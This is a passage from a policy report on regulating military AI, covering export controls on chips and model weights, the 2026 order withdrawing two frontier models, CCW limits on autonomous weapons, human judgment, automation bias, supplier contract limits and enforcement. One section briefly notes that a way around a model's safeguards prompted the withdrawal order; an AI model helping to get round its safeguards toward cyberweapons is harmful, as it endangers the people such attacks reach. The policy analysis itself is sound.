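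The United States then renegotiated the listing, and in December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents, along with software that only installs authorised updates. Jones attributes much of the dispute to the technology's broadly non-military uses. The original listing still had some effect on spyware. In 2016 Italy revoked the general export licence of Hacking Team, a Milan company, which then needed approval for individual sales outside the European Union.

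Any control on target-ranking software should include similar exemptions from the start. Researchers need to be able to share examples of how such software fails, and suppliers need to be able to warn foreign customers about faults. If A's licensing office took two months to approve a correction to the example system, B might spend those months using a version that mistakes ambulances for military vehicles.

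### American rules on chips and weights

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022 and has repeatedly changed the rules. In January 2026 it revised the conditions for licensing certain chips. According to the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary elsewhere.

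A company that can't buy chips may still be able to rent them in a foreign data centre. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it processes. That equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 design.

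The rule depends on function as well as hardware. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, because they do not pose the same threat. The requirement also applies if the chips' holder later switches them from a permitted use to a prohibited one, even if that holder took no part in the original export. Controls on military AI would need a similar provision for changes of use. The chip threshold would not affect the example system, which needs far less computing power.

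Model weights now have no separate entry on the American export control list. A rule of January 2025 would have required licences for the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The government never enforced the rule, announced its end in May 2025 and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### The order to withdraw two models

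On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

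The government worried that a way around Fable's safeguards could help someone build a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the method had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

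Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions the legal basis. Commerce cited a clause about military-intelligence uses by certain countries, but applied the order to all foreign nationals and did not explain what such uses the models enabled. It is also unclear whether access to a model counts as an export. A user sends a prompt and gets an answer without receiving the weights, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

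The rules do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as a deemed export, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. This would weaken Commerce's case if it replied that a rival can train its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it.

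Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The administration later drew up a "voluntary" framework for advanced models but had not published the text by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

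R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. The June order is a partial counterexample, because a government can stop access to a hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers, faster than it can stop a shipment of chips. But the order also cut off allies and American customers. If the example system had relied on Fable, B's officers could have lost it during an operation because of a dispute about hacking. Argüello warns that states that import a military AI system may become dependent on its supplier, and advises them to check which updates the supplier controls and what the supplier's home government can require of it.

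### Lists and catch-alls

A "catch-all" control applies to unlisted items if the exporter knows, or the government tells it, that the buyer plans to put them to a specified use. This applies the functional approach to trade, but in practice catch-alls cover few functions. SIPRI describes them as applying to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and to military uses in countries under a UN arms embargo. Some governments, including that of the United States, apply broader catch-alls to particular countries.

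A's government would probably not need a catch-all to control the original sale. The Wassenaar munitions list includes software specially designed for military command and intelligence, and the company adapted its model to rank targets for an army. The two kinds of control differ more in other cases:

| Event | List-based control | Catch-all control |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells B's army its civilian lorry counter, and B adds target ranking | No licence | Licence only if the company knows B's plan, or A's government informs it, and the law covers that use in B |
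| The company sends a monthly update for the same use | Licence, unless the first one covers updates | Licence only if the law covers B's use |
| An update lets the software send targets straight to an armed drone | New licence if the first one covered only advice to officers | Licence if A has named autonomous attack as a controlled use |
| B retrains the software or changes its instructions | No export, so only conditions in the first licence apply | The same |

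If A required a separate licence for every monthly update, the company would have to apply twelve times a year, and officials might still be considering one application when the next arrived. A could instead license a year of updates as long as the target categories, the underlying model and the connection to weapons stayed the same. A change to any of these would require a new licence, new tests and a new legal review, but the company could use much of the same evidence for the licence application and the review. B may also need a licence under its own law if it sends footage of its strikes to A for retraining, because it would be exporting military data.

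Companies can learn from a control list in advance what they may sell, but lists miss products that nobody anticipated. Catch-all controls can cover those products, but they depend on what the exporter knows and give officials a lot of discretion. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes the narrow margin between controlling too little, which lets adversaries acquire military capabilities, and controlling too much. For military AI, a sensible combination would be a list entry for finished targeting software and a catch-all for a short, published set of end uses. The company would then know what to ask the buyer and could write the answers into the contract as its own conditions of use.

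### Weights that anyone can download

Neither kind of control does much about weights that a developer has already published. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall them and that users can remove the built-in safeguards by further training. Downloading them also usually needs no licence, because of the exemption for information in the public domain. B could use a published model, its own drone footage and a few good engineers to build the example system without buying anything from A.

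Governments could try to stop developers from publishing weights, but American law makes this difficult. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to act. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech under the US constitution, according to *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026). A ban in one country might only change which models people use. An article in Just Security predicts that most governments, universities and startups will build on open models, and argues that shutting down American ones would lead them to use Chinese ones.

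Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. For military AI, most of these probably come after the model has been downloaded. B still needs labelled military data, and perhaps foreign engineers to adapt the model and connect it to its drones. Wassenaar's definition of technology includes technical assistance, so export licensing can cover that help. Such controls would do little to stop an army with its own skilled engineers, but they would have more effect on the many states that expect to buy military AI. They would also at least let A decide whether its companies take part.

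### Who gains from export controls

Export controls also divide states into those that grant licences and those that have to ask for them. Jones asks whether governments control emerging technologies to keep weapons from dangerous users or to monopolise them, and thinks recent American policy points towards monopoly for economic advantage. The American rule of November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts American-headquartered companies there if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The rule is unlikely to reassure the states that warned the UN in 2025 about discriminatory controls.

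It is unclear whether such controls preserve a lead. Contributors to Lawfare call it a fallacy that denying rivals access keeps the United States ahead.

Controls on military end uses are easier to defend than limits on chips and general-purpose models, because an exporting state can refuse to sell a buyer target-ranking software and still sell it models for its hospitals. Buyers would have more reason to accept these controls if exporting states applied the same criteria to allies and rivals and published their reasons for refusals. Exporting states could also offer faster licences to buyers that accept agreed tests and audits. Buyers would still have no vote on export decisions, and some might prefer suppliers in states with looser controls.

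## Limits on use

An export licence can restrict what State B buys, but B's officers decide each day where to fly the drones and which rankings to act on. Limits on use govern those decisions. States have drafted most of these limits for autonomous weapons, so they don't yet cover the example system, in which an officer approves each strike. B could still apply many of them to that system, and a wider agreement on military AI would probably borrow from them.

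### The two-tier approach

In a joint paper submitted to the CCW (2025), Brazil and other states describe the two-tier approach as widely supported. This approach would ban autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restrict the rest.

The December 2025 rolling text from the GGE on LAWS contains both tiers. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are "inherently indiscriminate" or otherwise can't comply with humanitarian law. It also prohibits using any autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. The second ban depends on the situation as well as the weapon. A munition that attacks anything with a large, hot engine might be lawful against a tank column in an empty desert and unlawful beside a motorway.

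These bans add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's delegate saying, just before the group adopted its final report in September 2026, that wherever the text uses "must", it only reflects duties that each state already has. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so those duties are narrower for it than for most states.

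Others wanted the first tier to go further. Human Rights Watch, in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control. The ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It would cover weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty.

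The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks. A wounded or surrendering soldier is protected, but a machine may not be able to tell someone raising their hands from someone raising a rifle. The ICRC also expects that police forces, armed groups and criminals would obtain the weapons. The case against the ban is that armies fight infantry as well as tanks, and some governments believe that machines could eventually distinguish soldiers from civilians better than frightened conscripts do. The group did not include the ban in the July 2026 draft, and the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for it in December. The ban would be one of the clearer rules available because it depends on what the weapon is set to attack, not on how well it performs.

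### Limits on targets, place, time and number

Under the December text, states should restrict weapons that remain legal to certain types of target, and limit the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. Forces should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or it should destroy or disable itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, including by learning during the operation.

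Limits on time and area keep the commander's information from going out of date. Suppose ten civilian vehicles an hour enter the area where a munition is searching for targets. The munition will encounter about five of them in a half-hour search and about 60 in a six-hour search, and the commander who approved the launch knew nothing about most of those 60.

A limit on the number of attacks protects civilians even when a weapon's tests were misleading. If the weapon can attack only three times before a human has to authorise more, it can make at most three wrong attacks, whatever its real error rate.

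Deactivation is harder to guarantee because an enemy may jam the radio link. The text accepts self-destruction as an alternative, which would allow the anti-tank artillery munition that delegates discussed in 2018. Self-destruction helps if the munition finds no target, but not if a school bus arrives and the munition mistakes it for a tank.

The main weakness is that the text only says states "should" take these measures and sets no numerical limits. A state could define an entire country as the permitted area and a month as the permitted time. A single limit for all weapons would make little sense, since a ship defending itself at sea needs different limits from a drone over farmland. But states could require commanders to write down the area, time, targets and maximum number of attacks before each launch. An auditor could then check whether the limits were reasonable and whether the weapon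 stayed within them.

The wording changed several times before the group finished. Human Rights Watch objected that the December text dropped a requirement that the weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. According to the ICRC, the July draft required these qualities of the weapon's operation and functioning, but no longer restricted use to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. UNODA lists another draft dated 3 September, the day before adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the adopted report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reported that in November states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without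 settling its legal status.

B could adapt most of these limits to the example system. It could restrict the rankings to tanks and artillery, and to the terrain and light in which it had tested the current version. A time limit would make each ranking expire after, say, ten minutes, because the vehicle may have moved or picked up passengers. A numerical limit would cap how many targets the software proposes to each officer per hour.

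### Control and human judgment

The most disputed limit concerns how humans must be involved. Some states have argued for "meaningful human control", which Bruun and colleagues take to imply constant, analytical decision-making by a person. Others think the necessary involvement depends on the situation. The chair's compromise was "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Judgment means deciding whether an attack is lawful and sensible, and control means being able to make the weapon follow that decision. An officer who understands the situation may still lack control because they can't stop the weapon, while one who can stop it may see only a red dot on a map and have little basis for judgment.

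Most states endorsed the phrase in 2025 but disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC hold that humanitarian law already implicitly requires human control and judgment. The United States considers them useful guidance for complying with the law, but not a legal requirement in themselves. India and Israel had reservations, including about whether the phrase would apply throughout design, deployment and use. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told a meeting in September 2026 that human control is important but that each state should decide its form.

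If the law already requires control and judgment, a commander who lets a weapon attack without them breaks the law even if it hits only tanks. If they are just good practice, the commander has probably broken the law only if the attack itself was unlawful or the precautions were inadequate. Investigators would find the first rule easier to apply, because they could examine how the commander made the decision without first proving that the target was civilian.

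By September 2026 the wording had become "control and human judgment". Because "human" no longer comes before "control", someone could argue that software may do the controlling. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant, direct human control at every phase.

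The campaigning organisation Article 36 said in 2025 that such terms are shorthand and need more specific obligations to give them substance, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. For B's officer, those obligations might be:

- to watch the video and not only read the software's label;
- to know in which conditions the current version tends to fail;
- to check at least one source that the software did not use, such as a current list of hospitals and schools;
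- to confirm shortly before the strike that the vehicle is the same one and that no civilians have arrived.

B would have obligations too. Assaad and Dorsey argue that humans must keep the authority to question or override recommendations, particularly when time is short. An officer who has to justify every rejection to a superior, but never an approval, does not have that authority in practice.

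Time may be the hardest requirement to meet. If an officer needs three minutes to check each vehicle properly, checking 500 proposed targets a day takes 25 hours. B would need at least four officers working eight-hour shifts, or a lower cap on the number of targets. Armies buy this kind of software largely to act faster with fewer people, so they have a strong incentive to shorten the checks instead.

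### How far people defer to machines

All these duties assume that a person who can reject a bad recommendation usually will. Experiments give reason to doubt it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Some had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. When the computer failed to flag an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction that the gauges plainly contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, although they had been told that the gauges were always right and the computer was not.

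Holbrook and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested a task closer to the work of B's targeting cell. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemy or civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and they decided whether it showed an enemy and whether to fire a missile from a drone. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they usually did so in both experiments, and their final answers were considerably less accurate than their first ones.

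People don't always defer, however. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those who knew a little more tended to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If officers behave the same way, a short introductory course could make B's problem worse.

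None of these participants was deciding whether to kill anyone, and few if any were trained targeting officers. The drone experiments showed pictures so quickly that it might have seemed reasonable to defer to a robot with a better memory. Real officers have more training and more at stake, but they may also be tired, hurried and used to software that is nearly always right. The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to an army, but the experiments show that putting a person in front of the screen is not enough to make errors rare.

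B could use the design of the drone experiments as a safeguard. The officer would classify the vehicle before seeing the software's answer, and the log would record both. If the officer then switched from "civilian" to "military", a second officer would have to review the video without seeing the first officer's or the software's answers. This would slow down only the doubtful cases. It wouldn't help with a blurred image that misled everyone.

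### Human decisions on nuclear weapons

Rival nuclear powers already support keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States told the other parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out such decisions. About sixty states, including the United States, endorsed similar language at a summit on responsible military AI in Seoul in September 2024. China did not, but that November Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

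Russia did not join any of these statements. It inherited a Soviet system called Perimeter, which reportedly can pass on a launch order if an attack has killed the country's leaders. Most accounts say officers in a bunker still have to take the last step. Some strategists see such systems as stabilising because they remove the enemy's incentive to strike the leadership first. However, the systems also leave very little time to discover a false alarm.

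The two main commitments differ in scope, since the agreement between Biden and Xi covers the decision to use a weapon, while the 2022 pledge also covers actions that inform the decision. Those actions would include judging whether an early-warning system has really detected missiles. A president who has ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning is in much the same position as B's officer with a ranked list, but with far more at stake. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false, partly because ground radar showed nothing. Human control was valuable in that case because Petrov had an independent source and was willing to doubt the computer.

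Nobody outside a nuclear command could verify either commitment, and none of the statements is a treaty. The commitments may hold anyway, because few leaders want a machine that can start a nuclear war without them. But that motive is weaker for warning software, which leaders may welcome if they expect it to give them a few extra minutes. In 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, but Russia and the United States voted against it. A useful next step would be for all nuclear-armed states to adopt the 2022 wording and add that a warning from a single system is never enough to justify a launch.

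### Limits set by suppliers

Companies can also limit use through their contracts, and in early 2026 the US defence department and Anthropic clashed over how far such limits may go. Anthropic refused to let the department use its Claude models, which were already in use on the department's classified networks, for mass surveillance within the United States or for fully autonomous weapons. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, recounted the dispute for a campaign group that favours a treaty on autonomous weapons.

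The department wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Officials said they had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should set the limits. They also argued that commanders can't depend on a company's permission in the middle of an operation.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to combine scattered, legally available data into a detailed picture of someone's life. Anthropic accepted other military work, including intelligence analysis and planning.

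When Anthropic held to its position in late February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

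OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break. Under its terms, the company's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because department policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can change that policy.

The department has a good argument about authority. Few people would want private companies to decide a country's defence policy, and a supplier with different values might use the same power to demand fewer restrictions. Anthropic's argument about reliability is also strong. Manufacturers routinely tell buyers the conditions in which their products are safe, and an aircraft maker can set a maximum speed without interfering in politics. The surveillance limit is harder to defend on those grounds because it concerns what a government ought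 to do, even if the software works perfectly. A company may still refuse to sell for that purpose, as it may refuse other business, and a government may end the contract and buy elsewhere, but punishing the company further is much harder to justify.

Supplier terms are a fragile basis for international rules. A buyer as large as the Pentagon can find another company, and a buyer that downloads a published model may have no terms to negotiate. The terms also don't cover many dangerous uses. For example, a ban on fully autonomous weapons would allow B's original arrangement, however little time the officer had. The company in A could achieve more with narrow conditions tied to its tests. It would need logs from B to know whether B kept to them, because it can't see how software runs on a closed military network.

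### Monitoring after deployment

The December text says states "must" have effective internal means to investigate and report incidents that may break humanitarian law, and to act on what they find. For the example system, B would compare the decision logs with what each strike hit.

That comparison is often difficult. Aerial video may show a burnt vehicle without showing who was inside, and the unit that chose the target has a reason to call it military. B should assign the assessment to people outside the unit and have them consider reports from hospitals, journalists and residents. They should also look at vehicles that the officers rejected or the software ignored, because studying only strikes would not reveal the tanks that the software missed.

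A rule for suspending the system needs a threshold. Suppose the approval allows one strike on the wrong vehicle in every 100, and B suspends the software after four such errors in 100 strikes. Software with a true error rate of exactly 1% would still be suspended about 2% of the time by chance. If the true rate had risen to 5%, B would suspend the software about 74% of the time, but only after at least four strikes on the wrong vehicle.

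B can get a warning without waiting for anyone to die. A second analyst could classify 50 flagged vehicles a day without seeing the software's answer or the officer's, which would give 500 comparisons in ten days. B could also track how often officers reject rankings. A sudden rise might mean the software had got worse, while a fall to almost zero might mean the officers had stopped checking.

A single occurrence of some events should lead to suspension, such as a strike on an ambulance that the software had listed as a target, use outside the tested conditions, or missing logs. Commanders may fairly object that switching off the software during a battle could also lead to deaths. B could first restrict the system, for example to ranking tanks in open country, and withdraw it completely if the fault could affect those rankings too.

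A neighbouring state or human rights organisation would see only part of this:

| Limit | What an outsider could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | What the strike hit, from wreckage and witnesses | What the software or officer thought it was |
| Place | Where strikes happened | Whether the system had any part in them |
| Duration | Flight times of some drones, by radar | How old the ranking was when the officer used it |
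| Number of attacks | The total number of strikes | How many a human authorised separately |
| Deactivation | A demonstration, if the state offers one | Whether it works under jamming |
| Human control and judgment | Almost nothing | The officer's time, information and freedom to refuse |
| Human decision on nuclear use | Public statements and doctrine | Everything inside the command system |
| Supplier terms | The contract, if the parties publish it | Most use on closed networks |
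| Monitoring and suspension | Published findings, or a fall in the number of strikes | The logs and the reasons for a decision |

Outsiders can observe the limits on place and target type most easily, but they still have to connect a strike with a particular system. Wreckage may identify an autonomous munition, but the example system leaves nothing at the scene. If B promised not to use the software in towns and then hit a bus in one, it could say that analysts had chosen the target by hand. A promise to apply the same checks to every strike in a town, with or without software, would remove that excuse.

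## Enforcement and the institutions that would run a regime

If investigators established that State B had used the example system to choose targets in a town after promising not to, other states would have to decide what consequences B should face. Their options would range from sending a diplomatic note to prosecuting a commander, but most of these responses work better against a small army than against a major military power. Most also need an institution to carry them out, and in 2026 states were still arguing about which institutions should handle military AI.

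### Complaints, lost contracts and sanctions

Governments would probably begin by asking B for an explanation, in private or at a meeting of the parties. To put pressure on a major power, they need evidence they can show each other and enough partners to share the consequences of offending it. They had both after the 2018 Novichok poisoning in Salisbury, when more than twenty countries expelled over 100 Russian diplomats. Two years later, laboratories found that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. Western governments blamed Russia, which denied involvement in both attacks. If Western governments were right, the expulsions did not deter Russia for long.

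B could also lose its supplier. If the company in A stopped work, or A's government withdrew its export licence, B would keep the last version of the software, but it would gradually become less accurate without retraining. This threat is weak against the United States or China, whose own companies build such systems. Other states might do better to pressure those companies. A firm that helped its government hide a breach could lose its contracts with every other army in the scheme, but only if the other buyers had agreed beforehand. Otherwise each would be tempted to make an exception for a good product.

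The UN Security Council can order all UN members to impose economic sanctions, but Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto the order. All five develop military AI, so the Council is unlikely to punish any of them, or a close ally of one. Groups of states can impose sanctions without the Council. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves and banned many exports to it. The sanctions hurt Russia, but it went on fighting. They also hurt the economies of the governments that imposed them. Those governments accepted such losses in response to an invasion, but would be very unlikely to accept them over a skipped software test. Sanctions on a major power are therefore credible only for the most serious breaches.

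### Holding states and individuals responsible

B couldn't escape responsibility by blaming the software. Under customary rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even when they disobey orders. A state that breaks international law must stop the violation and make full reparation, for example by compensating victims. If A's government kept licensing updates knowing that B used them for unlawful attacks, A might be responsible for assisting B.

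It is harder to prove that B broke a rule. An army that hits a bus by mistake after taking all feasible precautions has generally not violated humanitarian law, and B would say it took them. A treaty with specific duties would make a claim easier to prove. If it required B to log every decision and test every version, a missing log or test would be a breach regardless of who was on the bus.

The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, can act only if both sides have accepted its authority. In 1986 it ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. In 2022 the court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million over a war two decades earlier, and Uganda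 began paying that year.

The UN General Assembly's 2025 draft resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* affirms that international criminal law, which applies to individuals, covers autonomous weapons. But the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. An officer who looked at a bus for ten seconds and honestly mistook it for a troop carrier would probably not be guilty of a war crime, however careless the decision. Commanders can be guilty if they should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent them, but that rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and software can't commit one. A commander who kept using a version of the targeting software after learning that it regularly listed ambulances as targets would be at greater risk of conviction, but prosecutors would still have to prove what the commander knew.

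The court also relies on states to arrest the accused. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States are not members. The court can still try their nationals for crimes committed on a member's territory, and in 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin. Mongolia, a member, did not arrest him when he visited the following year. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on several of the court's judges and prosecutors.

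National law can fill some of these gaps because it needs no foreign government's consent. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each party to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty forbids states to do. B's parliament could similarly make it a crime to delete a decision log or field an unapproved version. Prosecutors could prove such offences without showing that anyone meant to harm civilians. In a major power, this takes a legislature willing to pass the law and courts that can examine secret evidence and rule against the government.

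Courts in supplier states may be easier to use. In February 2024 a Dutch appeals court ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel because of the risk of serious violations of humanitarian law. The Dutch supreme court later set that order aside but told the government to reassess the licence.

### The CCW review conference of November 2026

The CCW has gone further than any other forum in drafting international rules, though only for autonomous weapons. Its expert group was mandated for 2024 to 2026 to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties, 2025). The review conference in Geneva had to decide the next step.

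UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. In a video message to the conference, he asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had already proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol, meaning a new treaty attached to the CCW, by the end of 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. This version still aimed at a "draft protocol" (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

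The conference kept the two-year timetable but did not commit to a protocol. On 21 November it told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and to recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons.

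The consensus rule explains most of this result. Any of the CCW's 128 parties can block a decision, so the chair had to find wording that the most reluctant state would accept. Løvold notes that the parties adopted their last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003. The same rule will apply in 2028, when either country could again refuse a binding text.

A protocol would bind only the states that ratified it, so the United States and Russia did not need a veto to avoid its duties. They may have opposed a protocol because a treaty also affects what allies, courts and the public expect of states that have not joined it.

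ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledging that the glass could look half full or half empty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called the mandate "watered-down". The mandate is a small advance because the group must now write an instrument and not just its elements. That instrument would still not cover the example system unless the drafters extended its scope to decision support, which the same states could also block.

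### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few opponents can't stop a resolution. In December 2025 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, and one on military AI by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another text on autonomous weapons by 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Løvold lists Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States as the five opponents.

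The 2025 resolution called on CCW states to complete the elements of an instrument, and the 2026 text called on them to "advance to negotiations". Nearly as many countries supported this stronger demand. They did not all support a treaty, since an "instrument" can be voluntary. During the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. None of the resolutions is binding, and the General Assembly can't give orders to the CCW.

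The United States has changed its position on addressing military AI at the UN. In 2023 it voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and a General Assembly document from October 2024 lists it as a sponsor of the first resolution on military AI. A year later it voted against the follow-up to that resolution. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, it argued that deciding AI's future at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty. In 2026 it also opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies at the UN Disarmament Commission, a body open to all UN members. The Commission could then meet only informally.

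This objection seems to be partly about the UN as a venue. The US administration has proposed an alert system to China and keeps its own directive on autonomous weapons. The United States might therefore agree with a smaller group of states, or with a single rival, to some measures that it would reject in a UN resolution.

### Talks on the rest of military AI

The informal exchanges in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026 covered military AI more broadly, including software like the example system. The United States stayed away. Klare reports that participants considered options including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information. They agreed on none of them, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

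States came closer to agreeing on where to hold further talks. Just Security found that most wanted a new UN process. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join, and several wanted it to concentrate on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new process. Russia said it would accept a consensus-based dialogue that included all the major powers, and suggested the Disarmament Commission, where American opposition had just prevented a formal session.

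Many states wanted to know the future of the CCW's expert group before committing to another process, and it is now set to work on autonomous weapons until 2028. That makes it easier to give a separate working group a different job, such as handling declarations and incident reports for decision-support systems. Delegations may still struggle to staff it, and Just Security warns of fatigue after recent UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber operations and outer space.

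The Netherlands started a separate series of summits called REAIM, for Responsible AI in the Military Domain, to bring in companies and researchers and to discuss more than autonomous weapons. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, 58 countries agreed to a Call to Action, according to a submission by the Government of the Netherlands. The second, in Seoul in 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the closing document, and China and the United States did not. Kenya plans to host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027. The hosts have not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and in June the Russian delegation called the summits "destructive".

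The Dutch government also set up GC REAIM, a commission of independent experts that worked for 18 months on *Responsible by Design* (2025). The title refers to building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start, which fits a lifecycle approach well. But the commission can only advise, and states can ignore its report without consequences.

The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy came closest to combining function and lifecycle stage. It asks states to give each military AI capability an explicit, well-defined use and to test it for that use throughout its life. The declaration is voluntary, and nearly sixty countries have endorsed it since its launch in 2023, but not China or Russia. Just Security reports that the United States has suspended its work on the declaration. The text still stands, but the endorsing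 states no longer have a leader to organise meetings or ask what each has done. Another endorsing government could take over that role without a new negotiation.

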